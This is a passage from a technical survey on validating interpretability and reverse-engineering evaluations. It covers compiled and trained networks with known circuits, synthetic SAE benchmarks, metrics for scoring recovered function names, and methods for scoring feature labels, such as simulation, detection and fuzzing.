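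Malware adds obfuscation, which REBench doesn't yet include. Tests on malware usually depend on leaked or published source code, and the malware for which source is available may not be typical.

### Compiling a program into a network

Trained networks have no equivalent of debug symbols, so some interpretability researchers build networks whose workings they know in advance. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) compiles programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language designed to match what transformers can do. A step that handles each token separately becomes an MLP block, and a step that gathers values from other positions becomes an attention head.

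One program computes the fraction of the tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", its two variables have these values:

```
token         x     a     c     x
is_x          1     0     0     1
frac_prevs    1    1/2   1/3   1/2
```

Tracr first works out which values each step can produce and which steps depend on which. It then translates each step into a block, arranges the blocks in layers and fills in the weights. Each variable gets its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to the others. The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions, twelve for the input and one each for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The correct label for the `is_x` dimension therefore comes from the program, just as the name `save_packet` comes from the source code.

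Lindner and colleagues proposed these models as tests for interpretability methods but mainly used them to study superposition. They trained a matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions while preserving the computation. The compressed models dropped information that the program didn't need and stored less important features in overlapping directions.

### Training a network to follow a known circuit

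Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue in *InterpBench* that Tracr's models are too unlike trained ones. Most of the weights and activations in Tracr's models are zero, and without compression none of their features are in superposition. A method tuned to work well on these models might work badly on others.

Their alternative is to train an ordinary-looking network to follow a known program. They assign each step of the program to an attention head or MLP block. Suppose they assign `is_x` to one block. They run the network on "aaaa", but replace that block's activations with its activations on "xacx". With the same replacement, the program outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, and training penalizes the network if its output differs.

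With this procedure alone, parts of the network with no assigned step can still influence the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore swap activations in those parts as well and penalize any change in the output. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on held-out inputs. The full benchmark has 86 networks.

They know which head or block carries out each step, but not which direction inside a block represents `is_x`. They aren't fully certain even about whole blocks, because setting unassigned parts to zero sometimes changed the output. They concede that the intended circuits may not be entirely true, though many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

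Gupta and colleagues used the networks to compare methods that search for circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat a method called Subnetwork Probing. An earlier comparison had found the two about equal, but it used only a handful of tasks, and the correct answer to some of them was uncertain. A faster method based on gradients did poorly, possibly in part because of how the networks were built. Their gradients were very small, perhaps because Gupta and colleagues had trained them until they performed perfectly. A variant that averages gradients over several points did about as well as ACDC.

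InterpBench doesn't test labels. The paper doesn't use the benchmark to test SAEs either, because a small network with one task has too few features.

### Functions with known descriptions

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tests the wording of labels using purpose-written functions instead of dissecting a network. Language models describe more than 2,000 of these functions, whose correct descriptions are known, by trying inputs. Some functions do arithmetic or edit text. The functions most like neurons are the 140 that return a high value for words related to one concept, such as road transport, and the 60 that do so for either of two concepts.

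A language model, Vicuna-13B, computes these values by following an instruction. The instruction is known for certain, but the function itself depends on how Vicuna follows it. As a check, people listed words for each concept. Those words scored 0.85 on average, and words listed for other concepts scored 0.08.

Another model graded each description by using it to choose which of three words the function would respond to. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, successfully described 56% of the concept functions when it chose its own inputs, and 89% when it was given ten words to start with, two of them related to the concept. Without those starting words, it tended to begin with words like "apple" and "dog", which don't help find a function that responds to spiders.

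Across the whole benchmark, the best system failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often missed exceptions, as in a function that returns a country's capital unless the country is in Asia. SAE features with absorption have the same kind of exceptions. The failure rate is out of date, but the benchmark is still a good way to check whether newer explainers miss exceptions.

### Drawing what a label describes

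The output neurons of a trained image classifier have known meanings, because each stands for a class, such as "coffee mug", that people chose before training. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) used these neurons to validate a test for neuron labels. A text-to-image model generates 50 pictures from the label, and the test measures how often a generated picture activates the neuron more than an ordinary photograph does. By chance, this would happen half the time.

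For 50 output neurons in each of four classifiers, the correct class name scored 0.98 or 0.99 and random names scored 0.44 to 0.49. The test can therefore distinguish a correct label from an unrelated one, but it may not detect a label that is too narrow. If a neuron responds to all mugs, pictures drawn from "red coffee mug" should activate it as well as pictures drawn from "mug".

Kopf and colleagues then applied the test one layer earlier, where nobody knows the right labels. Labels from CLIP-Dissect and INVERT scored 0.73 to 0.96, depending on the classifier, and labels from MILAN scored 0.44 to 0.65. MILAN sometimes produced labels like "white areas", which the image generator may have been unable to draw, so a low score could result from the generator rather than the label. INVERT had an advantage because it chooses its labels to maximize the same measure.

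*LINE* (2026) uses CoSy to evaluate a newer labeling method. That method also generates pictures of candidate concepts, so the evaluation relies on much the same tool that helped produce the labels.

### Planting features in synthetic activations

Before labeling an SAE's features, we need to know whether they are real. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on synthetic activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and summed about 20 of them, with varying strengths, to make each activation. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time.

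When every planted feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, though they accounted for about 67% of the variance in the activations. One of these, BatchTopK, had a close match in its dictionary for only 3 of the 3,200 planted directions. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. An explainer could still have labeled the remaining dictionary entries, but the labels would have described mixtures of features.

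In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made the data more realistic. Their 16,384 planted features tend to occur together in certain combinations, and many form hierarchies, so that, for example, a feature for golden retrievers could be active only if the one for dogs was. They trained SAEs with 4,096 features because they assumed that real SAEs also have fewer features than the language models they are trained on. They scored each SAE feature by how well its activity matched that of the nearest planted feature, and the best type of SAE had an F1 score of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the most common planted features, so the SAEs missed information that was available in the data.

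These results look much better than those of Korznikov and colleagues, but the two scores measure different things. At least 12,288 planted features had no SAE feature of their own and didn't lower the F1 score. The directions also overlap less, because two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in 100 dimensions and less than 0.04 in the 768 dimensions that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used.

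*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses planted features to evaluate common benchmarks, comparing SAEs' scores on them with how well the SAEs recover the features in this dataset.

### Are constructed networks too clean?

All of these substitutes leave out whatever their builders didn't think of, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the most important limitation of their own benchmark. Some real features may not be linear directions, and the benchmark's settings for the number of features and their correlations are guesses, because nobody knows these values for a language model.

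The usual reply is that failure on an easy case can still rule a method out. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny network trained on one task won't find one in a large language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make a similar point about SAEs. When an SAE does badly on a real model, people can blame the assumption that features are directions. That assumption is true by construction in their synthetic data, yet SAEs still make mistakes there.

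This is a good argument as long as the constructed case is easier, which it may not be in every respect. The small gradients in InterpBench's networks seem to have made the task harder for one method than it would be in an ordinary network. If Linsefors is right that MLP neurons have little superposition, then 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions could be harder to separate than the features in a real network. The argument also supports only negative conclusions, so TopK's 99.9% is no reason to trust a TopK dictionary trained on a language model.

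Another reply is to show that constructed cases behave like real ones. InterpBench's networks have weights distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data, the type of SAE that reconstructs activations best is poor at finding the planted features, and the type that finds them best is poor at reconstruction. Researchers had already seen this pattern in language models. The match is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso already knew about the pattern.

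In *SAGE* (unrelated to the labeling agent of the same name), Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) take a real model doing a specific task, find the activations that matter for it, and compute the features the task should require. This provides ground truth for a trained network, but that ground truth is only as good as the researchers' account of the task.

Reverse engineers have a simpler version of this problem. A stripped Unix utility and a piece of malware are both machine code, produced by the same sorts of compilers for the same processors. The utility may be unrepresentative, but researchers can measure how much that matters by adding other kinds of programs, as Won and colleagues did with firmware. Constructed networks raise a harder question, because trained networks may not contain anything like a variable with its own direction or a block that performs a single function, and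 compiling more RASP programs won't answer whether they do.

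## Scoring a recovered name against the original

Researchers can compare the name a tool predicts for a stripped function with the original from the debug copy, but they have to decide how much credit a near miss deserves. Won and colleagues explain the scoring in REBench with an example in which the original is `extract_trim_name` and the tool suggests `get_file_name`. The suggestion scores between 0 and 0.8, depending on the metric.

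### One pair of names under several metrics

Most metrics split each name into a set of lowercase words. If P is the set of words in the predicted name and O is the set in the original, the usual definitions are:

```
exact match     1 if the names are identical, otherwise 0
edit distance   fewest characters to insert, delete or change
Jaccard         |P ∩ O| / |P ∪ O|
precision       |P ∩ O| / |P|
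recall          |P ∩ O| / |O|
F1              2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Here |P ∩ O| is the number of words the two names share, and |P ∪ O| is the number of distinct words across both.

Exact match is the strictest measure. *REFORGE* (2026), a benchmark for naming decompiled functions, ignores capitalization and separators, so `getFileName` would match `get_file_name`, but our pair still scores 0.

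Edit distance compares names character by character. Turning `get_file_name` into `extract_trim_name` takes ten edits, four insertions and six substitutions. Dividing by the 17 characters of the longer name gives a relative distance of 0.59. Spelling is a poor guide to meaning, though. The opposites `min` and `max` are two edits apart, while the near-synonyms `size` and `length` are six apart.

The word-based metrics count only `name` as a match. Each name has three words, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1/3. Jaccard is 1/5, because the two names contain five distinct words in total. Some researchers compute Jaccard on short runs of characters instead, which gives 5/22 for pairs of adjacent characters.

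| Metric | Score for the pair |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 |
| Relative edit distance (0 is best) | 0.59 |
| Jaccard, words | 0.20 |
| Jaccard, pairs of characters | 0.23 |
| F1, words | 0.33 |
| F1, with synonyms | 0.67 |
| F1, as Won and colleagues report it | 0.80 |

### Giving credit for synonyms

The last two rows count `get` as a match for `extract`. Won and colleagues take their synonyms from CodeWordNet, which Jin, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *SymLM*, built for their own naming system. Jin, Pei and colleagues trained three models that turn each word into a vector, with words used in similar ways in function names close together. They took each word's five nearest neighbors from each model and kept a neighbor if it came from two of the models, if it had the same first letter as the word and a relative edit distance below 1/3, or if one word began with the other, as `memory` begins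 with `mem`. They then removed bad candidates by hand, which matters because words with opposite meanings, such as `start` and `stop`, are often used in similar ways.

With `get` accepted, two of the three predicted words match two of the three original words, so precision and recall are both 2/3 and F1 is 0.67. Won and colleagues get 0.8 because they count `trim` as a missing word but don't count `file` as a wrong one, which makes precision 1. Under the formulas in *SymLM*, every predicted word without a match is a false positive, including `file`.

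This looks like a mistake in the example rather than a rule of the benchmark. In another of the paper's examples, a model gets two of four variable names right and scores 0.5, which is correct only if the two wrong names count against it. Precision in the paper's results is also about as low as recall, whereas the lenient rule would have raised precision toward 1.

Papers can also differ in how they average scores. Jin and colleagues average precision and recall over all functions and then compute F1 from the two averages. Suppose one prediction has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, and another has the reverse. Each has an F1 of 0.5, but precision and recall both average 2/3, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

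A list of synonyms will always have gaps. SymLM predicted `compare` for a function called `equality_comparator` and scored 0. Embedding metrics avoid the list by converting whole names to vectors u and v and measuring the cosine similarity between them:

```
similarity = u · v / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)
```

VarCLR is a model trained on variable names for this purpose. Its score for our pair depends on the trained vectors, so we can't work it out by hand. Embedding scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline. In Asjad's experiment, which used a different embedding model, acceptable synonyms scored less than twice as high as names matched to the wrong functions.

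*REFORGE* describes word-level F1 as a lower bound on how much meaning a tool has recovered, because a good name that shares no words with the original scores zero. But F1 can also overstate how much was recovered, because it treats a name as an unordered set of words. For example, `convert_int_to_hex` gets a perfect score against `convert_hex_to_int`, although it describes the opposite operation. Benoit and colleagues acknowledge that other metrics are needed to capture word order, but keep F1 as their main metric.

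*REFORGE* also reports the best score among several suggestions for each function. This score is an upper limit on what an analyst could gain from a shortlist, because the benchmark uses the original name to pick the best suggestion.

### The original name is one of many possible names

All these metrics treat the original programmer's choice as the right answer, but another programmer would probably have chosen differently. In *How Developers Choose Names*, Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021) gave 234 students and professional developers short descriptions of programming problems and asked them to name the variables, constants, data structures and functions they would need. Many descriptions were in Hebrew so that participants wouldn't just copy English words from them.

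The researchers estimated the probability that two developers would choose the same name by squaring each name's share of the answers and adding the results:

```
probability of the same name = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …
```

If half the developers chose `size`, 30% chose `length` and 20% chose `len`, the probability that two developers picked at random chose the same name would be 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. In the experiment, the median probability over 47 versions of the questions was 6.9%. Papers on binary analysis, including those by Won and colleagues and Jin and colleagues, cite 6.9% as the figure for functions, but only 11 of the 47 versions were about functions, and the median for those was 4.6%.

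The estimated chance that two people would choose the same name varied widely. For a data structure describing a maze, 28 of 35 people gave the same name, and the estimate was 65%. At the other extreme, 41 people gave 40 different names to a function that checks for unused credit card benefits. The formula gives 2.6% for that function, which is too high because it includes the chance of picking the same person twice. Only one of the 820 possible pairs of people agreed, or about 0.1%.

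Later experiments found similar results. The median was 4.9% in *Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research* (2021) and 6.0% in *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (Alpern, Lazer and colleagues, 2024). The 2024 study was closer to a reverse engineer's task because it asked people to suggest better variable names for working Python code in which single letters had replaced the originals.

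Alpern and colleagues also analyzed how people's chosen names differed. One constant held the number of points for each correct answer in a quiz. About 95% of the names mentioned the score in some form, such as `score`, `points` or `pts`. But some people tied the points to the question and others to the answer, and only some specified that the answer had to be correct. Two of the names, `points_per_question` and `correct_answer_score`, get an F1 of 0 when scored against each other, or 0.33 if `points` counts as a match for `score`, although both people understood the code. So a tool's F1 of 0.3 may be better than it looks, and a fairer comparison would be with a second programmer's score.

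Original names aren't always the best ones. In a second experiment by Feitelson and colleagues, people first learned to construct names by choosing the concepts, then the words for them, then the order. Independent judges preferred the resulting names to those from the first experiment by two to one. *In Nomine Function* (2019) gives the example of a function originally named `get_home_enviroment`, for which a model working from the stripped program predicted "get home dir". The function finds the path of the user's home directory, so the prediction is arguably better, but its word-level F1 is only 0.67. The paper suggests collecting several acceptable names for each function.

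In the first experiment, people mostly understood names that others might have chosen, and 98 out of 100 agreed that `arrangeFilesByName(files)` sorts a list of files. They agreed less about details. For `pay(hours, rate)`, 49 people thought the function calculates an amount and 36 thought it transfers the money. A reverse engineer would want to know which it does, and recovering the exact original name wouldn't tell them.

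### AsmDepictor's conflicting scores

AsmDepictor predicts function names from machine instructions. *A Transformer-based Function Symbol Name Inference Model from an Assembly Language* (Kim, Bak and colleagues, 2023) reports an F1 of 0.715 for it. Won and colleagues contrast this with scores of 0.351 and 0.05 from a comparison on 64-bit PC code in the SymGen paper, but don't make clear which system got which. The 0.351 is probably SymGen's, since it is close to SymGen's usual score on such code, and the 0.05 AsmDepictor's. If so, AsmDepictor's score in the 2023 paper by Kim, Bak and colleagues is about 14 times its score in the SymGen paper.

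Differences in the data probably explain most of the gap. Kim and colleagues used about 520,000 functions and assumed programs would be compiled with heavy optimization. Jiang and colleagues included all four optimization levels and removed near-duplicates. Kim and colleagues also removed duplicates, but AsmDepictor worked best when they left addresses and constants in the instructions unchanged. Two copies of a function at different addresses could then be counted as different functions, and one could end up in the training data and the other in the test data.

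SymLM's F1 fell steeply when Jiang and colleagues tested it on their dataset, so changing the dataset can greatly change the score.

Differences in scoring probably matter less. Jin and colleagues found that CodeWordNet and their other name processing together raised SymLM's F1 by 16.7% on one processor, far less than a factor of 14. But metrics with similar names can be hard to compare. Kim and colleagues also report 0.754 on their own measure, Jaccard*, which accounts for word order and length. For any single pair of names, ordinary Jaccard is never higher than F1, so a Jaccard* score above the F1 suggests that Jaccard* works quite differently from ordinary Jaccard.

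### Testing names on reverse engineers

A high score is useful only if it means the names help people understand code. Yang, Grandel and colleagues tested this in *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (2025) with 40 people who had reverse-engineering experience: 30 students, nine professionals and one unemployed person.

Each participant saw four decompiled functions and answered two questions about each, such as what value a variable would hold at a certain line. The functions came from the web server lighttpd, the encryption library OpenSSL and a set of standard Unix utilities. For each function, the researchers randomly gave the participant either plain Hex-Rays output or the same output with names and types predicted by DIRTY.

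DIRTY made no significant difference to accuracy or speed. After adjusting for experience, the person and the question, Yang and colleagues estimated that DIRTY lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 7%. The 95% interval runs from roughly a 40% fall to a 45% rise, so the study could have missed a real benefit or a real harm. Participants with DIRTY's names took an average of 26 seconds longer per question, with an interval from 7 seconds faster to 59 seconds slower, so a large time saving on these functions is unlikely.

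DIRTY's effect varied between functions, which the averages don't show. It seems to have helped with a function that joins two file paths, where it correctly identified one argument as text. On a function that looks up an array element, people who answered one question correctly took over three and a half minutes longer with DIRTY's names. DIRTY had called a variable `ret`, which suggests a return value, but the function never returns it.

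### Two swapped names

The clearest harm came from `postorder`, a function that visits every node of a tree and calls another function on each one. Here are the two versions, shortened:

```c
/* Hex-Rays */
postorder(_QWORD *a1, __int64 (*a2)(__int64, _QWORD *), __int64 a3)
    v5 = a2(a3, a1);

/* with DIRTY's names and types */
postorder(tree234 *t, void *e, cmpfn234 cmp)
    ret = e(cmp, t);
```

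Participants had to identify which of the three arguments was the tree, which was the function to call, and which was extra information to pass along. In the Hex-Rays version, the type of `a2` shows that it is a function. DIRTY correctly predicted that the arguments included a tree and a function, but it gave the function's name and type to `cmp`, which is the extra information, instead of to `e`, which is the function.

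Almost everyone with the plain output answered correctly, while nearly half of those with DIRTY's names got it wrong. Most of the people who were misled said they had taken the answer from the names and types. Those who answered correctly had checked the line containing the call. One wrote, "I ignored the types and looked at the use."

Across all four functions, people who answered incorrectly rated DIRTY's types as more helpful than people who answered correctly did. Participants also strongly preferred DIRTY's names to the placeholders, even though the names hadn't improved their answers, so DIRTY would have looked like a success in a study that collected only users' opinions.

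Similarity metrics are bad at catching this kind of mistake. A placeholder like `a3` and a misleading name like `cmp` can both score 0 against the original, but a reader who sees the placeholder still has to check the code. Feitelson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Avidan and Feitelson in which misleading names were worse for comprehension than consecutive letters of the alphabet. Scoring a whole function at once can hide a swap completely. For most of their metrics, Yang and colleagues joined all of a function's names and types into one string, so swapping two of them would barely have changed the result.

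### Correlations based on four functions

Yang and colleagues then tested whether people did better on functions where DIRTY's output was more like the original. They used several automatic metrics, and also had 12 programmers rate the similarity. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts short sequences that two texts share, and codeBLEU adds information about the structure of the code. BERTScore compares texts using embeddings from a general language model. The table gives the correlations, with an asterisk for those that were statistically significant:

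| Similarity measure | With time taken | With correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.26* | 0.08 |
| codeBLEU | 0.26* | 0.08 |
| VarCLR | 0.26* | 0.08 |
| Jaccard | 0.52* | −0.22* |
| BERTScore | 0.01 | 0.23* |
| Programmers' ratings, variable names | 0.26* | −0.12* |
| Programmers' ratings, types | 0.11* | 0.05 |

Several correlations between similarity and comprehension are significant, although the paper's summary reports none. In most of these, greater similarity went with worse comprehension, as people took longer on functions whose names were closer to the originals. Only BERTScore was significantly associated with more correct answers.

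These figures don't show that better names make code harder to understand. Each metric gave one score for each of the four functions, so there were only four scores to compare with people's performance. BLEU, codeBLEU and VarCLR presumably have identical results because the correlations use ranks and all three metrics put the functions in the same order. If DIRTY did best on a function with difficult questions, similarity would appear to slow people down. The analysis covered only answers from people who saw DIRTY's names, so it couldn't separate the effect of the names from the difficulty of the function. The significance tests also overstate the strength of the evidence if they treat many answers about the same four functions as independent.

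The experiment was narrower than its general conclusions suggest. It tested one naming tool, which is older than GenNm and today's language models, on output from one decompiler. Three-quarters of the participants were students. The functions came from ordinary open-source programs, had at most 50 lines and could be understood on their own. In a large program, an analyst also uses names to decide which of thousands of functions to read, and a rough name might help more with that than with answering questions about a function the analyst is already reading.

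The study also had no group that received the original names, so we can't tell whether DIRTY's names were too inaccurate to help or whether even perfect names would have made little difference on functions this short. If the original names wouldn't have helped either, a tool could reach an F1 of 1 and still show no benefit in this test.

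## Scoring a feature label by how well it predicts activations

Researchers usually score a feature label by testing whether it is enough for a language model, called the scorer, to predict when the feature activates. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), most current work uses either OpenAI's system or Delphi, a system from the research group EleutherAI. Delphi costs about 150 times less to run.

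### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced simulation scoring, the OpenAI method. The scorer receives the label and some texts and predicts the activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the true activations, computed over all the tokens together:

```
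r = Σ (a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ (a − ā)² × Σ (p − p̄)² )
```

Here a is the true activation on a token, p is the predicted activation, and ā and p̄ are their averages. Suppose the true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 0 and 8, and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 5 and 5. The averages are 2 and 2.5, and r = 20 / √(48 × 25) = 0.58. Doubling every prediction would leave r unchanged, so the scorer only has to get the relative sizes right.

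A rare feature would rarely be active in a small random sample of text, so researchers usually mix random texts with those that activate the feature most strongly. This is called top-and-random sampling, and it favors broad labels. *Open source automated interpretability for sparse autoencoder features* gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A scorer that predicted activation on every "stop" could still get a high correlation, because most occurrences of "stop" in the sample would be in texts that activate the feature, and few would count against the label.

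Paulo and colleagues, who built Delphi, replaced the predicted activations with yes-or-no questions. They note that a typical SAE feature is active in less than 0.01% of contexts, so a label mainly has to get right whether the feature is active at all. In detection, the scorer decides whether a passage contains any token that activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether they fit the label. A label that identifies the right word but omits its context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so comparing the two scores can show what is wrong with the label.

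A common score for both tasks is balanced accuracy:

```
balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating texts accepted
                         + share of other texts rejected)
```

If the scorer accepts 9 of 10 activating texts and rejects 8 of 10 others, the score is ½ × (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. A scorer that accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin scores 0.5 on average.

### What 0.85 means for a rare feature

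Suppose the feature in this example activates on one passage in 10,000. Out of a million passages, 100 activate it, and the scorer accepts 90 of them. The scorer also accepts a fifth of the other 999,900, which adds about 200,000 false positives. Only about one in 2,200 accepted passages activates the feature.

The last column of the table shows the scorer's precision if it still accepts 90% of the activating passages but makes fewer false alarms.

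| Other passages accepted | Balanced accuracy | Accepted passages that activate the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.850 | 0.04% |
| 1% | 0.945 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.950 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 0.950 | 47% |

The last two labels would work very differently in practice, but their balanced accuracy is the same to three decimal places. The usual test sets are also too small to tell them apart. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, used 50 activating and 50 inactive texts per feature. Even if a scorer made no false alarms on 50 inactive texts, its actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 inactive texts with no false alarms.

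Balanced accuracy is useful for comparing rare and common features because it doesn't depend on how common a feature is. But someone using a label to find text that activates a feature needs to know the label's precision. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) measured precision for the labels GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even among the 0.6% of neurons that were well explained according to GPT-4's own scores, precision was only 0.64, so more than a third of the predicted activations didn't occur.

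### Testing the scores themselves

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) proposes two sanity checks for scoring methods. Both start with a unit whose meaning is known and a list of the inputs that contain the matching concept. The extra-labels test doubles the list by adding random inputs, to imitate a label that is too broad. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the list, to imitate a label that is too narrow. A useful score should fall in both tests.

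Balanced accuracy barely changes in the extra-labels test when a unit is rarely active. Suppose a unit is active on a fraction f of inputs and starts with a perfect label. Doubling the list of inputs marked as active always lowers precision from 1 to 1/2 and F1 from 1 to 2/3. But the false alarms make up only f/(1 − f) of the inactive inputs, and balanced accuracy falls by half of that. The drop is 0.056 when f is 0.1, but only 0.00005 when f is 0.0001.

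Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on units from vision and language models, using 18 scoring methods. The table gives the percentage of units whose score fell by more than 0.001:

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, evenly sampled inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
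| Share of strongly activating inputs that fit the label | 98.7% | 0% |

Only five methods passed both tests: plain correlation, F1, cosine similarity, the Jaccard index and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation failed when it was computed with top-and-random sampling. Methods that generate new inputs from the label, such as CoSy, have the opposite weakness and tend to favor labels that are too narrow.

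In another experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues measured how consistently each method ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Plain correlation scored highest, at 0.88, while correlation with top-and-random sampling scored 0.66. These results favor sampling evenly, but for a feature that activates on one passage in 10,000, the scorer would have to process a million passages to include about a hundred that activate it. Researchers adopted top-and-random sampling to avoid this.

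### Separating the ways a label can fail

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scores a label on four measures, because a single number can't show what is wrong with it. For clarity, a language model writes texts that fit the label, and the researchers check whether these activate the feature more than ordinary texts do. For responsiveness and purity, a language model rates natural texts for how clearly they express the label's concept. Responsiveness is high if texts with the concept activate the feature more than texts without it. Purity is high if the feature's strong activations come only from texts with the concept. Faithfulness uses steering to test the feature's effect on the model's output.

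One feature responded to the phrase "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". The label scored well on responsiveness and purity because the natural texts that activated the feature mentioned belts. Its clarity was low, presumably because a model that is asked to write about belts mostly writes about clothing. Another label correctly described a feature's main concept but had low purity because the feature also responded to other things.

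Puri and colleagues also examined the labels from Dami Choi and colleagues' fine-tuned explainer. The 10% of labels with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. Picking labels by simulation score would therefore have selected features that were, if anything, more polysemantic.

FADE still relies on a language model's ratings. GPT-4o mini gave the same rating as the larger GPT-4o for 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as unrelated to the concept and 79% of those it rated as clear examples. For texts rated as partly expressing the concept, the two models' ratings matched only 45% of the time. FADE discards these partial cases, which avoids some of the disagreement but also removes the texts that would best test where a concept ends.

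### How much a score depends on the sample

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly and changed one part of the procedure at a time: the corpus, the random choice of activating texts, the explainer or the wording of the label. They summarized the results with the intraclass correlation:

```
ICC = variance between features
      / (variance between features + variance within features)
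```

The variance within features measures how much one feature's score changes from run to run. An ICC near 1 means that the scores mostly reflect lasting differences between features, and one near 0 means that they mostly reflect the run. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. Each cell gives the result for SAEs on Pythia-160M and then on Apertus-8B, another language model:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
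|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of activating texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Rewording a label barely changed its simulation or detection score but did change its fuzzing score, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against using fuzzing alone. Choosing different activating texts had a much larger effect. For simulation and detection, the ten best-scoring features on one sample of texts overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random sets of ten would.

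This was not visible in the averages, as the mean detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four corpora. The mean score for a whole SAE may therefore be fairly stable, but researchers who select the highest-scoring features for further study are partly selecting at random.

Even average scores may not be enough to compare types of SAE. For simulation scores on Pythia, the choice of texts accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Which type scored higher also depended on the scoring method. The researchers recommend repeating the scoring with several draws and treating an ICC below 0.5 as a warning.

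Some of the instability may reflect real differences between datasets. A feature could be easier to describe on Wikipedia than on computer code, but that wouldn't explain the differences the study found between two collections of general web text. A low ICC can also arise because the sampled features are about equally well described, so there is little real difference between them to measure. The study used one scorer model and one layer of each network, so it doesn't show how much those choices matter.

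### Random networks and random directions

If a high score showed that an SAE had found something a network learned, features from a network that had learned nothing should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by replacing the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and training SAEs on the activations. (This differs from Paulo and colleagues' test of an untrained SAE, whose labels scored close to chance. Here the SAE was trained and the network wasn't.)

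They measured fuzzing by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the scorer rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one. On the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the results for trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests an explanation. In a random network, the word "moon" enters as the same vector every time, and the random layers may preserve enough of the difference between words for an SAE to learn a feature for "moon". The label "the word 'moon'" is correct and predicts activations well, even though the network learned nothing. Features from random networks did tend to respond to one or a few specific tokens. In trained networks, activations spread over more tokens in later layers.

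Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores don't show whether SAEs find anything extra in trained networks. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was wider for small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that they could use scores to distinguish a trained one-layer network from a random one.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network, Gemma-2-2B, and restricted the SAE. In one version, each feature's decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Labels for this SAE scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. Some labels were abstract, such as one for words expressing kindness and positive traits.

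This result is less extreme than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to its starting point. The encoder was also free to learn, and it determines when a feature activates, which is all the label has to predict. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder weights at random values and trained just the thresholds and the decoder, only about 30% of the labels scored above 0.7. So label scores seem to be a poor test of a feature's decoder direction, but they do depend on whether its activation pattern is random.

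### Scoring without the label

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) asked how high a score could get if the scorer ignored the label. Neuronpedia stores old fuzzing runs for an SAE on GPT-2 small. In a typical run, a language model judged 20 activating passages and five inactive ones. Chen compared the language models with simple rules on 1,001 runs covering 500 randomly chosen features.

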